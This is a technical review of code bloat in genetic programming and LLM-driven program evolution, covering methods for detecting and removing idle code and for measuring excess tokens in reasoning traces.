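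On the curve-fitting problem, the average exponent was about 1.0 over generations 12 to 50 and 1.9 over generations 12 to 400, close to the predicted 2. These averages exclude the run that became stuck on a three-node program. On the multiplexer problem, the exponent rose from 1.25 to only 1.5 by the end. Langdon ruled out chance and the smaller size of the multiplexer programs as explanations for the lower exponent. More likely, crossover had almost stopped affecting what these huge programs did. In some generations, every program had the same fitness, so selection became random and no longer pushed size upwards.

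Once fitness stops improving, the cumulative bloat ratio rises only because the programs are getting longer. If they are already much longer than at the start and their length grows with the square of time, doubling the number of generations roughly quadruples the ratio, so a run stopped at generation 200 will look far more bloated than an identical run stopped at generation 100. Runs need to be compared at the same generation or after the same amount of computation.

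Langdon later returned to the multiplexer with much longer runs. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) reports that trees kept growing even after the whole population had reached the maximum fitness of 64. In a typical run with 500 programs, the whole population first reached it in generation 312. Fitness could not improve after that, but crossover still occasionally produced a child that scored less than 64. Such children never became parents, and they tended to be small. Of 6,695 low-scoring children in one run, 90% came from a first parent (the one that supplies the root of the tree) that was smaller than average. Selection against these children was enough to keep the population growing over thousands of generations.

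In this situation, the bloat ratio for a single interval is practically meaningless. After generation 312, about a third of the generations contained only perfect programs, 28% contained one imperfect program and 18% contained two. If one program out of 500 scores 60 instead of 64, the mean fitness is 63.992. If the next generation has no imperfect programs and the mean size grows by 1%, fitness improves by 0.0125% and the ratio is 80. If the imperfect program appears in the second generation instead, the ratio is −80. In both cases, the useful information is that the programs got larger with no fitness left to gain.

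Langdon also saw long periods in which the average tree shrank, and suggested that bloat has a natural limit. Once trees are so large that crossover almost never damages their working part, nearly all programs are equally fit and their size changes at random. If they shrink enough for crossover to do damage again, selection resumes and they grow. Langdon estimated that these effects balance at a tree size of about the population size multiplied by the size of the working part, or about 25,000 nodes for a population of 50.

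Langdon tested this in ten runs with populations of 50, no size limit and up to 100,000 generations. The largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of that run's maximum. Across all generations, the median of the average tree size was 42,507 nodes, less than twice the predicted size. This supports a limit of roughly the predicted size. It does not confirm the exact formula, because Langdon did not know how large the working part was in these runs and only two of them solved the problem. Because the trees shrank so much, a bloat ratio calculated from only the first and last generations could miss almost all the growth in between.

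### Which code is responsible

Growth that far outpaces fitness gain is strong evidence that a population contains excess code, particularly if the growth continues after the problem is solved. But comparing the two doesn't show which code is excess. Langdon examined a perfect program from generation 400 of one of the long multiplexer runs and found that only 111 of its 15,495 instructions affected its output. Its size and fitness would have been the same if all of them had.

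A low ratio also doesn't rule out idle code. The tree x·x + x from the opening example grew from five nodes to seven, which removed all its error. It then grew to eleven by adding the idle branch 0·x. If we apply the formula to these single trees instead of population means, it gives 0.4 after the first change and 1.2 after the second. Both values are low, although four of the eleven nodes are useless. An eleven-node tree in which every node was necessary would also score 1.2.

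The ratio also doesn't show why programs grew. In *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) studied programs written as lists of instructions. They argue that when a program is a given number of instruction changes from the best program, adding instructions is more likely to produce a better child than removing them. If they are right, growth is a by-product of looking for improvements. In Langdon's solved populations, which had no improvements left to find, programs grew because small, damaged children were discarded. Two runs could therefore have the same ratio for different reasons, and a remedy for one might do nothing for the other.

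Langdon had to look inside the program to find the 111 working instructions. The system checked each branch's output on all 64 input combinations and traced which branches could still influence the root.

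## Finding removable code in an evolved program

An investigator can look for idle code by tracing how a program's parts connect, comparing the values they compute, or removing parts and checking what changes. The tests below are ordered roughly from quickest to strongest. The quickest takes one pass through the program without running it, while the slowest require running thousands of shortened versions.

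The type of intron partly determines which test works. A structural intron has no connection to the output, like an instruction whose result is never used. A semantic intron is connected to the output but doesn't change it, like the branch 0·x. Schlender and Alderliesten make a similar distinction but call the unconnected kind syntactic. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, idle code is mainly structural in programs written as lists of instructions or as circuit-like graphs, and mainly semantic in trees.

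### Tracing back from the output

In linear genetic programming, a program is a list of instructions that read and write numbered storage slots called registers. Suppose the input x starts in register r1, and the output is whatever r0 holds at the end:

1. r2 = r1 × r1
2. r3 = r1 + r2
3. r2 = r2 + r1
4. r3 = r3 × r2
5. r0 = r2 + 1

The investigator starts with a list of needed registers that contains only r0 and works upwards from the last instruction. If an instruction writes to a register on the list, the investigator keeps the instruction, crosses that register off, and then adds the registers that the instruction reads. The investigator can remove any instruction that writes to a register not on the list.

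Here, instruction 5 writes to r0, so it stays, and r2 takes the place of r0 on the list. Instruction 4 writes to r3, which isn't on the list, so it can go. Instruction 3 stays and adds r1 to the list, instruction 2 can go, and instruction 1 stays. The three remaining instructions compute x² + x + 1.

The result holds for every input because it depends only on how the instructions are connected. This simple version assumes that the program has no jumps or loops. It also finds only structural introns. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Neurogenetic Programming Framework for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that their generated programs often contained code that changed the state and then completely reversed the change. If the program above added 1 to r2 and then subtracted it, the backward trace would keep both instructions.

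### Masked branches

Every node in a tree connects to the root, so tracing connections alone finds no removable code. But some functions ignore one input when the other has a certain value. Langdon's multiplexer programs used the logical functions AND and OR and their opposites, NAND and NOR. If one input to an AND is always 0, the output is always 0, whatever the other branch computes. A constant 0 also fixes the output of a NAND, and a constant 1 fixes the output of an OR or a NOR.

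Langdon's system supplied no constants, but evolution readily built them. For example, NAND(D0, D0) inverts the input D0, so the five-node branch AND(D0, NAND(D0, D0)) always gives 0. Constants also arise in large trees because logical functions lose information. Each input is 1 in half of the 64 test cases, so it carries 64 bits of information over all the cases. Combining two different inputs with one of these functions leaves about 52 bits, and after many levels none may be left. The branch then gives the same output in every case, and a single constant could replace it.

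The computer records each branch's output on every test case, then works down from the root, skipping masked branches and everything beneath a constant. The nodes it reaches are the effective code. One run stopped after 5,355 generations, when a tree hit the limit of a million nodes. The effective code in that run averaged 497 nodes, most of them close to the root.

Langdon's 64 test cases cover every possible input to the multiplexer, so the result holds for all inputs, as it does with a backward trace. Programs that work with ordinary numbers are rarely tested on every possible input.

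Multiplying by 0 masks the other operand, just as AND with 0 does. In the fourteen-node program from the earlier section, x·x + (max(x, |x|) + (1 + 0·x)), 0·x is therefore always 0 and 1 + 0·x is always 1, so replacing the last branch with 1 leaves ten nodes. The test doesn't detect that max(x, |x|) equals x at the five measured points, because neither expression is constant.

### Comparing every pair of branches

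Banzhaf and Bakurov's algorithm can find this kind of redundancy. It compares all the branches in a tree with one another:

1. Record the output of every branch, including single leaves, on the training data. The computer already calculates these outputs when it scores the program.
2. Measure the difference between the outputs of every pair of branches.
3. List the pairs whose difference is within the tolerance, which is zero for exact simplification.
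4. Take the largest branch on the list and replace it with its smallest equivalent.
5. Remove that branch and all the branches inside it from the list, and return to step 4 until the list is empty.

At the five points, x, |x| and max(x, |x|) all give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The branches 0 and 0·x also match, as do 1 and 1 + 0·x. The largest branch with a smaller equivalent is 1 + 0·x, which has five nodes, so the algorithm replaces it with 1. This also removes 0·x. Next, the algorithm replaces the four-node branch max(x, |x|) with x, which leaves the seven-node program x·x + (x + 1).

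The two branches can be in different parts of the tree. In one of Banzhaf and Bakurov's examples, 3·X₁ on one side of the tree replaces X₁ + X₁ + X₁ on the other. But the shorter version must already exist in the tree, so the algorithm cannot turn (x + 1)·(x + 1) − x into x·x + x + 1. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the program's size, from 91 pairs for 14 nodes to 499,500 for 1,000.

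Banzhaf and Bakurov tested the algorithm on five real-world regression datasets of 103 to 1,005 cases each. They did 30 runs of 100 generations with populations of 100 and no limit on tree depth. One setting used 80% crossover and 20% mutation, and another reversed the proportions. They simplified copies of the trees, so the simplification could not affect the search.

In these runs, exact simplification shrank programs two- to threefold, while approximate simplification shrank them 10- to 20-fold but made the best programs worse. Banzhaf and Bakurov set the tolerance for approximate simplification at the 2.5th, 5th, 10th or 20th percentile of all the differences within a tree. After 40 to 50 generations, simplifying a population this way left only about 15 to 25 distinct programs, so much of the variety among the original trees was superficial.

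The exactly simplified trees also grew during the runs, though much more slowly than the originals. This growth may have been functional, or it may have been excess code that the algorithm could not remove because the tree contained no shorter equivalent. In about 1% of cases, rounding errors in large trees made the exactly simplified program's output differ slightly from the original's.

### Testing whether a replacement does harm

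Comparing two branches can mislead when they match only approximately, because the nodes above them can amplify or cancel the difference. For example, a difference of 0.001 matters if the node above multiplies it by a million. *Pruning of genetic programming trees using permutation tests* (Rockett, 2020) therefore judges each change by its effect on the whole tree. The method replaces a branch with its average output over a set of validation data and compares the squared errors of the original and changed trees.

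If the replacement made no difference, it wouldn't matter which errors came from which tree. The permutation test pools the two sets of squared errors, splits them at random into two equal groups, and records the difference between the groups. Rockett repeated this 10,000 times for each replacement. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference as large as the difference between the two trees' errors, the replacement has made the tree significantly worse, and the branch stays. Otherwise, the constant replaces it.

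For example, the average of max(x, |x|) over the five points is 2. Replacing this branch with 2 gives squared errors of 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, while the original errors are all zero. Only six of the 252 ways to split the ten errors into two groups of five (2.4%) put all four non-zero errors in the changed tree's group, so the branch stays. But if we replace only |x| with its average, the squared errors are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A random split gives a difference at least that large in 56 of the 252 cases (22%), so the change passes the test even though the program is now wrong at two of the five points.

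Five points are very few, but the example shows that finding no significant harm does not mean there is none. Rockett considers accepting a harmful change the more serious error, because wrongly keeping an idle branch only leaves the program longer than necessary. Testing many branches also requires a statistical correction, and Rockett chose one that preserves more of the test's ability to detect harm.

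Rockett evolved formulas for ten curves of one variable, using 20 training points and 20 validation points, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The maximum tree size varied between experiments, from 16 to 256 nodes. Pruning the best tree from each run reduced the median size by about 20%. On one curve with a limit of 128 nodes, the median fell from 126 to 97. The removed branches had a median size of only three nodes, and many of them combined two constants or subtracted x from itself.

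In more than 95% of the accepted replacements, the test returned a probability of exactly zero, which Rockett took to mean that the tree's output had not changed. Rockett had expected to find many branches that were only approximately redundant. The result suggests that most of Banzhaf and Bakurov's much larger reductions from approximate simplification came from removing code that had some effect. But the two experiments are not directly comparable. Rockett pruned only the best trees and capped their size. The method also allowed only constants as replacements, so it could not replace max(x, |x|) with x.

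On 1,000 new points, pruning left the error of most trees unchanged. When Rockett used 100 training points instead of 20, pruned trees improved more often than they got worse. This is probably because the validation test compares the pruned tree with the original. If the original fits the curve badly, a simpler version that fits just as badly may pass.

### Deleting code at random

The tests described so far need either rules about what each function ignores or a suitable replacement for each branch. *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) uses random deletion, which needs neither. Push is a language designed for evolving programs. A Push program consists of instructions, values and bracketed blocks, and it will run with these parts in any order as long as the brackets balance.

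In 80% of steps, the method deletes one or two randomly chosen items, which may be whole blocks. In the other 20%, it removes the brackets inside an item. The new program replaces the old one only if it has exactly the same score on every test case. Checking every case separately matters because a deletion could improve one score and worsen another without changing the total.

Spector and Helmuth ran 10,000 simplification steps on each of several evolved solutions to four problems, including multiplying three-bit numbers and counting the words in a text. They repeated the process 100 times for each program, and it reliably reduced program size on all four problems. The repetitions are necessary because different random choices can lead to different final programs.

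*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) compared five versions of the method on evolved solutions to 24 introductory programming exercises. All five greatly reduced the average program size, in most cases to half or less. The 10,000 steps take as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000, a small addition to a run of several hundred generations.

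The weakest version only deleted instructions, up to four at a time. Versions that sometimes restored a deleted instruction while deleting others produced smaller programs on average, probably because they could move on from a program that no single deletion could shorten. The differences between versions were small compared with the overall reduction in program size.

Some Push programs count the instructions waiting to run and use that count as a number. Deleting one of these instructions can change the output even if the program never runs it. Two of the versions therefore sometimes replaced an instruction with one that does nothing, which keeps the count the same.

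### Minimising patches and knocking out instructions

When evolution modifies an existing program, the investigator needs to find out which edits matter. Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, starts by removing large blocks of edits and checking whether the desired behaviour remains. When it cannot remove any more large blocks, it tries smaller ones, down to single edits.

*Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (Liou, Awan and colleagues, 2022) applied a simpler version that removes one edit at a time. Their system evolves edits that make programs for graphics processors run faster. For a program that aligns DNA sequences, which an expert had already optimised by hand, the best result contained 1,394 edits and improved performance by 28.9%. Liou and colleagues dropped each edit whose removal reduced performance by less than 1%. The remaining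 17 edits still improved performance by 28%.

They measured each removal against the program with the earlier removals already made. This prevents them from discarding both of two edits that can replace each other, but it also allows many small losses to add up. The total loss here was only 0.9 percentage points, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a small total. Rockett's method always compares the pruned tree with the original, so small losses can't add up unnoticed.

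Liou and colleagues were minimising running time, so an edit could be useful without affecting the output. One edit duplicated a write to a part of memory that no later code used. A backward trace would mark the extra write as removable, but the extra write made the program 1% faster on one processor, for reasons Liou and colleagues could not explain.

Knock-out experiments replace an instruction with an inert one instead of deleting it, so the program's length stays the same and any effect comes from losing the instruction. In *Information content of colored motifs in complex networks*, Adami, Qian and colleagues (2011) used knock-outs on digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. Programs that evolved to perform logical operations received extra computing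 time, and by the end the evolved program had about 56 instructions.

Adami and colleagues knocked out instructions singly and in pairs. For instructions i and j, they measured the interaction as

ε = ln[(w_ij × w_0) / (w_i × w_j)]

Here w_0 is the fitness of the intact program, w_i and w_j are its fitness after each single knock-out, and w_ij is its fitness after both. If the two instructions act independently, ε is zero. If the intact program has a fitness of 1, neither single knock-out changes it, and the double knock-out reduces it to 0.1, then ε is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, which shows that the instructions can replace each other. If each single knock-out reduces fitness from 1 to 0.1 and the double knock-out also leaves it at 0.1, ε is about +2.3, which suggests that both instructions belong to the same mechanism.

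The original program had no pairs of instructions with an interaction stronger than 2 in either direction, but the final one had 610, about 40% of the 1,540 possible pairs among its 56 instructions. Not all of these were duplicates. Adami and colleagues note that positive interactions are generally more common in such programs. Even so, single knock-outs would have given a very incomplete account of how this program worked.

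### Duplicates and parts that cancel out

The double counting that can occur with max(x, |x|) gets worse as the duplicated branches get larger. If f(x) is a branch of 100 nodes, the program max(f(x), f(x)) has 201 nodes. An investigator who tests each copy against the full program will count 200 nodes as excess, but deleting one copy and the max node removes only 101.

The choice of replacement can also cause the opposite error, keeping code that could be removed. In max(f(x), f(x)), Rockett's method would replace one copy of f(x) with its average value, which changes the output wherever f(x) is below that average. If the change is large enough for the test to detect, the method will keep both copies. Comparing branches correctly shows that one copy can be removed, because the whole expression has the same output as f(x).

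The investigator can avoid double counting by making each successful deletion permanent before trying the next. Once one copy is gone, deleting the other changes the output, so that copy stays. But the result may depend on the order of deletion. Either argument of max(x, |x|) can be deleted without changing the output at the five points, but deleting |x| leaves x, which has one node, while deleting x leaves |x|, which has two. Trying different orders and keeping the shortest result reduces this problem.

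Deleting one part at a time can also miss excess. In (a + 1) + (b − 1), removing either the +1 or the −1 changes the output, but removing both leaves a + b and cuts the tree from seven nodes to three. Making deletions permanent doesn't help, because neither deletion is acceptable by itself. Banzhaf and Bakurov's algorithm would also miss this, because a + b doesn't appear anywhere in the original tree. The investigator has to delete both parts together.

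Testing every group of instructions soon becomes impossible. A program of 56 instructions has 1,540 pairs, 27,720 groups of three, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ groups in total. Random deletion tries only some of them. In a program of 200 instructions, a random choice of two picks a particular pair once in 19,900 attempts on average. If earlier deletions have reduced the program to 50 instructions, the chance rises to one in 1,225. Delta debugging tests far fewer groups because it deletes blocks of neighbouring instructions, but it may miss two instructions at opposite ends of the program that cancel each other out.

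Liou and colleagues made an exhaustive search practical by first shortening the list of edits. Testing every combination of the original 1,394 edits would have required more than 10⁴¹⁹ runs. They cut the list to 17 edits, five of which had the same effect alone as alongside the others. The remaining 12 depended on one another and had 4,096 possible combinations.

The search showed that four edits produced most of the improvement from this group. The first worked by itself. The second and third made the program fail its tests unless the first was present, and the fourth needed the other three. An investigator who added each edit alone to the original program would have rejected three of the four as harmful. The final program needed all four because together they changed how it passed data between parallel calculations.

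### Inputs outside the tests

Most of these tests show only that a part can be removed for the inputs tested. Liou and colleagues found an example in a simulation of a virus spreading through the lungs. Evolution had removed a check that stopped the program from reading beyond the edge of the simulated tissue. The shortened program ran 20% faster and passed its tests on a 100 by 100 grid, where reading past the edge did no visible damage, but it crashed on a 2,500 by 2,500 grid. Adding a border of zeros around the grid made it safe to remove the check and kept a 14% improvement.

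Holding back a second set of inputs until the end makes such mistakes easier to catch. For the DNA program, Liou and colleagues used 30,000 pairs of sequences during evolution and another 4.6 million to check the final version.

Removing code can also improve results on new inputs. In the experiments by Helmuth and colleagues, every shortened program had the same errors on the training cases as the original. On some problems, more of the shortened programs passed every unseen test, with an increase of as much as 25% on one problem. On another, shortening made programs less likely to pass.

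When code is judged by its effect on speed, whether it counts as removable may also depend on the computer. Deleting one synchronisation instruction from the DNA program made it 4% faster on a newer graphics processor but did not speed it up on an older one. The shortened program passed all its tests, but the manufacturer's programming guide advises against removing that instruction, and Liou and colleagues could not establish when removing it was safe.

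## Examining programs evolved by language models

Crossover and mutation change programs at random. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, and OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, have a language model write the changes instead. AlphaEvolve shows the model some of the better-scoring programs, the model writes a new version, and an evaluator runs and scores it (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The model can return a whole program or a list of search-and-replace edits.

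Programs evolved by language models are written in ordinary languages such as Python and C++, with named functions and comments. This can make a useless edit look like a deliberate improvement, and harder to spot than a useless branch such as 0·x. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that generated about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe was meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Late in the run, the best programs had comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", probably because one prompt asked for a crazy idea. The final program also had complicated gating that an early variant lacked. Its test error was 2.53%, against 2.87% for the early variant and 3.53% for a standard attention probe, so some of the later code may have helped. But these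 figures are for whole programs, so they can't show whether the gating was responsible.

### Convergence without selection

The argument that bloat comes from the large number of long programs assumes that the search is unbiased among equally good ones. Language models are strongly biased toward some programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. They ran 150 of these chains, one for each combination of 50 prompt wordings and three starting programs. To compare structures, they reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its control flow but omits details such as directions and actions.

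In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so more than 93% of its changes returned to a structure it had already used. The median was about 10 skeletons, while classical subtree mutation produced about 143 per chain. Asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 140 skeletons on average, compared with 1.7 when the prompt asked for "a small mutation". The number also varied by model, from as few as one for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning.

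Gurkan and colleagues limited the depth of the classical trees to keep them about as small as the model's programs. This suggests that a model's edits don't inflate programs the way random mutation does. However, the experiment studied variety rather than growth, used a single small language, and did not measure what the programs did.

Many systems also keep long programs deliberately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) notes that the archive can use program length and code complexity to maintain diversity. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), each archive had 48 cells, defined by code complexity and by how far the program compressed a text, and each cell kept only its best program. A complex program could therefore survive without beating a simpler one in another cell. The mean program size in such an archive is a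 poor indicator of bloat.

### Tracing what the edits do

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve, with five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations. The dataset contains 10,672 programs, with the parents, prompts and scores needed to reconstruct how each one arose.

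A language model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human annotator's 74.5% of the time. The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers in the code. Other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm, and 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an external library, though only 104 edits did this.

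Most edits never reached the final program. The chain of parents from the best program back to the starting one had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. A run can therefore discard most of its edits and still produce a program with little excess code.

Some edits restored deleted code. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line within five iterations, and later deleted and restored it again. Across all runs, a median of about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose over the run in 118 of 121 cases. The paper's main text describes these lines as byte-identical, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes changes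 to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers, so the share of exact copies may be lower. Because a restored line may be useful, the 30% measures repetition in the search rather than useless code in the final program.

Pelleriti and colleagues also returned to 36 points at which a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but they typically reached 76% of its score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the specific program is not. The 76% is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it is a percentage of the whole score, not of the improvement. If an edit raised the score from 0.90 to 0.94, a replay that returned the parent program would reach 96% of the new score without recovering any of the gain. One of their examples, which also scored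 96%, was a return to the parent.

### Tuning an earlier program

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants, to separate the effect of new code from the effect of better constants. For each program, a language model chose up to eight constants, such as step sizes and cooling rates, and proposed a range for each. A Bayesian optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values, choosing the first eight at random and using earlier results to guide the rest. Tuning improved 22 programs and left eight unchanged. For the other six, the best combination it found was worse than the original settings.

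On the mathematical tasks, 13 of the 15 tuned programs tested matched or beat the best program from the entire run, and the median difference was 0.025 in favour of tuning. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem finished with a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of the same run scored 0.886.

The late edits in these runs were therefore mostly replaceable with one model call and 24 evaluations. They may still have raised the score, and deleting them from the final program might lower it again. The comparison also doesn't show that they added excess code, because it covered only scores and not program lengths. If the tuned program is shorter than the final one and scores at least as well, it is a shorter equivalent under a reference that considers only the score.

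It also favoured the earlier program, which was the only one to receive tuning. Suppose a program from the middle of a run scores 0.80 and the final one scores 0.90. If tuning raises the first to 0.92, the later edits look unnecessary. But if the same tuning would raise the final program to 0.97, the new code written in between adds 0.05 to the score. An investigator should tune both programs before comparing them.

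Late improvements are common in some other tasks. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports that most of the gain came in the first five of 100 iterations, but the best program appeared at iteration 50 or later in all but one planning domain. Tuning the earlier programs would show whether the later improvements needed new code.

### Comparing systems at the same cost

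A matched-budget comparison also tests whether a long series of edits was necessary, by measuring what a simpler method achieves with the same resources. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Independent sampling means asking a model for many separate programs and keeping the best. Sequential sampling means generating a batch, showing the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asking for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

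| Tasks | Budget per task | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten programming-contest problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The more elaborate systems had no consistent advantage, although the mathematical results rest on a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem and independent sampling did poorly in the machine-learning competitions. How a person set up the problem sometimes mattered more than the choice of method. On one mathematical problem where lower is better, all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached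 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

Other studies found that evolution helps. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary components produced better results than repeatedly prompting a model with the initial program. In *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026), the training score fell when the system stopped building on earlier improvements or stopped selecting programs by score.

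Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count the budget. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Generating a program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling. Evolution uses more tokens because its prompts contain the current program and others from the archive. Excess code is therefore a greater burden here than in classical genetic programming, since it uses tokens every time the program appears in a prompt.

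With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly levelled off. But in the experiments by Pelleriti and colleagues, tuning produced its largest gain on the Heilbronn problem. Independent sampling followed by tuning might therefore close some of the gap, though neither study tested this.

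### Code length and score

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of code size against score. It reports the size and complexity of programs evolved for three tasks: general numerical optimisation, packing items into bins, and finding short routes through a set of cities. The amount of code rose consistently during runs of one family of systems, LLaMEA. More complex programs tended to score better on the first two tasks but worse on the third.

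The route-finding task shows the clearest sign of bloat. Complexity increased with the number of evaluations, although one of the two systems found a near-optimal solution within the first 20 evaluations and never improved on it. But the measurements don't show which code was idle. They also don't capture the effect of tuning, because two programs that differ only in their constants have the same structure.

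Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median run on the mathematical tasks, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants. Length barely changed on the contest tasks, where the starting programs were already long.

The one report of programs getting shorter gives conflicting figures. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved programs to land a simulated spacecraft. They report that increasing the number of model calls from 45 to 200 raised the average reward from 66.6 to 143.6 and cut the program from 80 lines to 59. But their results table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs, and if that is correct, the program grew.

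Asking models for simplicity has had mixed results. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026), the prompt limited methods to three input features. Those from gpt-oss-120B consistently stayed within the limit. Claude's did not but generalised better, although this may reflect a difference in ability between the models. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes the benchmark SlopCodeBench, in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most cases, the code became wordier and its structure got worse. Instructions about code quality reduced both problems at the start but did not slow their growth.

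None of these studies reports how much of a finished program could be deleted without loss, so they have no figure comparable to Langdon's count of 111 working instructions out of 15,495.

### Removing code from these programs

Random deletion and delta debugging need only a program and a way to score it, so they also work on Python or C++. The units removed can be lines, functions or the edits recorded during the run. If only six edits separate the starting program from the final one, an investigator can test all 64 combinations, although many will fail because later edits rely on code from earlier ones. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) records which functions and constants each edit changed and how every metric changed. These records help identify which changes may have affected a metric, but if one edit changes two functions, only testing each change separately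 can show which one mattered.

Comments are easy to remove from a finished program because they don't affect its output. During the run, though, the model reads them and may use them when it writes the next version.

Side effects make it harder to trace a program's output back to the code that produced it. A function may return nothing and still fill a table that another function reads, so the investigator has to follow shared data as well as returned values. Comparing the outputs of two pieces of code can also miss side effects, because both can return the same value but change shared data differently.

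Deleting an idle line can change a program's score even when the investigator fixes the random seed. If the line draws a random number and never uses it, deleting it shifts every later draw. The investigator therefore needs to run both versions with many seeds and compare the distributions of scores.

Testing a deletion can take many runs. Gideoni and colleagues evolved programs that arrange several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. Even with ten repetitions of each question, the accuracy of a simple majority vote among five answers had a standard deviation of more than one percentage point. Reducing it to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions. They recommend giving every candidate a small first evaluation and repeating the test only for the promising ones. The same approach would suit a long list of possible deletions. The original program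 also needs fresh runs, because search tends to pick programs that scored high by chance in their first evaluation. A shortened version can therefore fall below the recorded score even if the deleted code had no effect.

Time limits also make it harder to tell what a piece of code contributes. AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for a mathematical object, and scores them by the best one they find in a fixed time. If an unnecessary calculation takes up a tenth of the time in each search step, deleting it lets the program complete 11% more steps, which may raise the score. Running the program with and without the calculation, first for a fixed number of steps and then for a fixed time, separates the calculation's effect on each step from its effect on speed.

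The score itself may be a poor guide to which code is useful. In a task to schedule 300 database transactions, Oved and colleagues found that the highest-scoring program placed only three, yet received five times the baseline score. They caught the error by rerunning the program and counting the transactions it placed. In a deletion test based on that score, code that scheduled the other 297 could count as excess.

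## Counting tokens spent after the answer is reached

An investigator can delete code from a program and run the rest to test it for bloat. The quickest tests of a reasoning trace look for the point where the model reached its answer and treat everything after it as excess, without editing the text.

Researchers define the point where the answer is reached in different ways. It may be where the correct answer first appears in the text, where the answer stops changing, or the earliest step after which the model answers correctly if forced to stop. Another approach compares the whole trace's length with that of the shortest correct trace for the same question. The same trace can be 50% excess by one measure and 90% by another.

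### The first correct answer in the text

Chen and colleagues divide a response into solutions, which are stretches of text that each state an answer. A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, marks the boundaries. Outcome efficiency is then an average over N questions:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ (c × F/T)

T is the total number of tokens in a response, F is the number up to its first correct answer, and c is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. When QwQ-32B-Preview added 2 and 3, it reached the correct answer after 39 of its 901 tokens, so the response scores 39/901, or 4.3%.

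On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.0%. Both models date from the winter of 2024–25, so these figures describe early reasoning models. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct.

The score mixes redundancy with errors. A conventional model usually writes one solution and stops, so F equals T. Every correct response then scores 1, every wrong one scores 0, and the average is simply the model's accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B got 75.4% of MATH-500 right, so its outcome efficiency is also 75.4%, and the missing 24.6 points are all errors. Dividing the score by accuracy roughly separates the two effects:

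| Model | Test | Accuracy | Outcome efficiency | Efficiency divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | ASDIV | 96.9% | 41.9% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 | 93.0% | 52.3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 96.4% | 51.0% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 38.4% | 82% |
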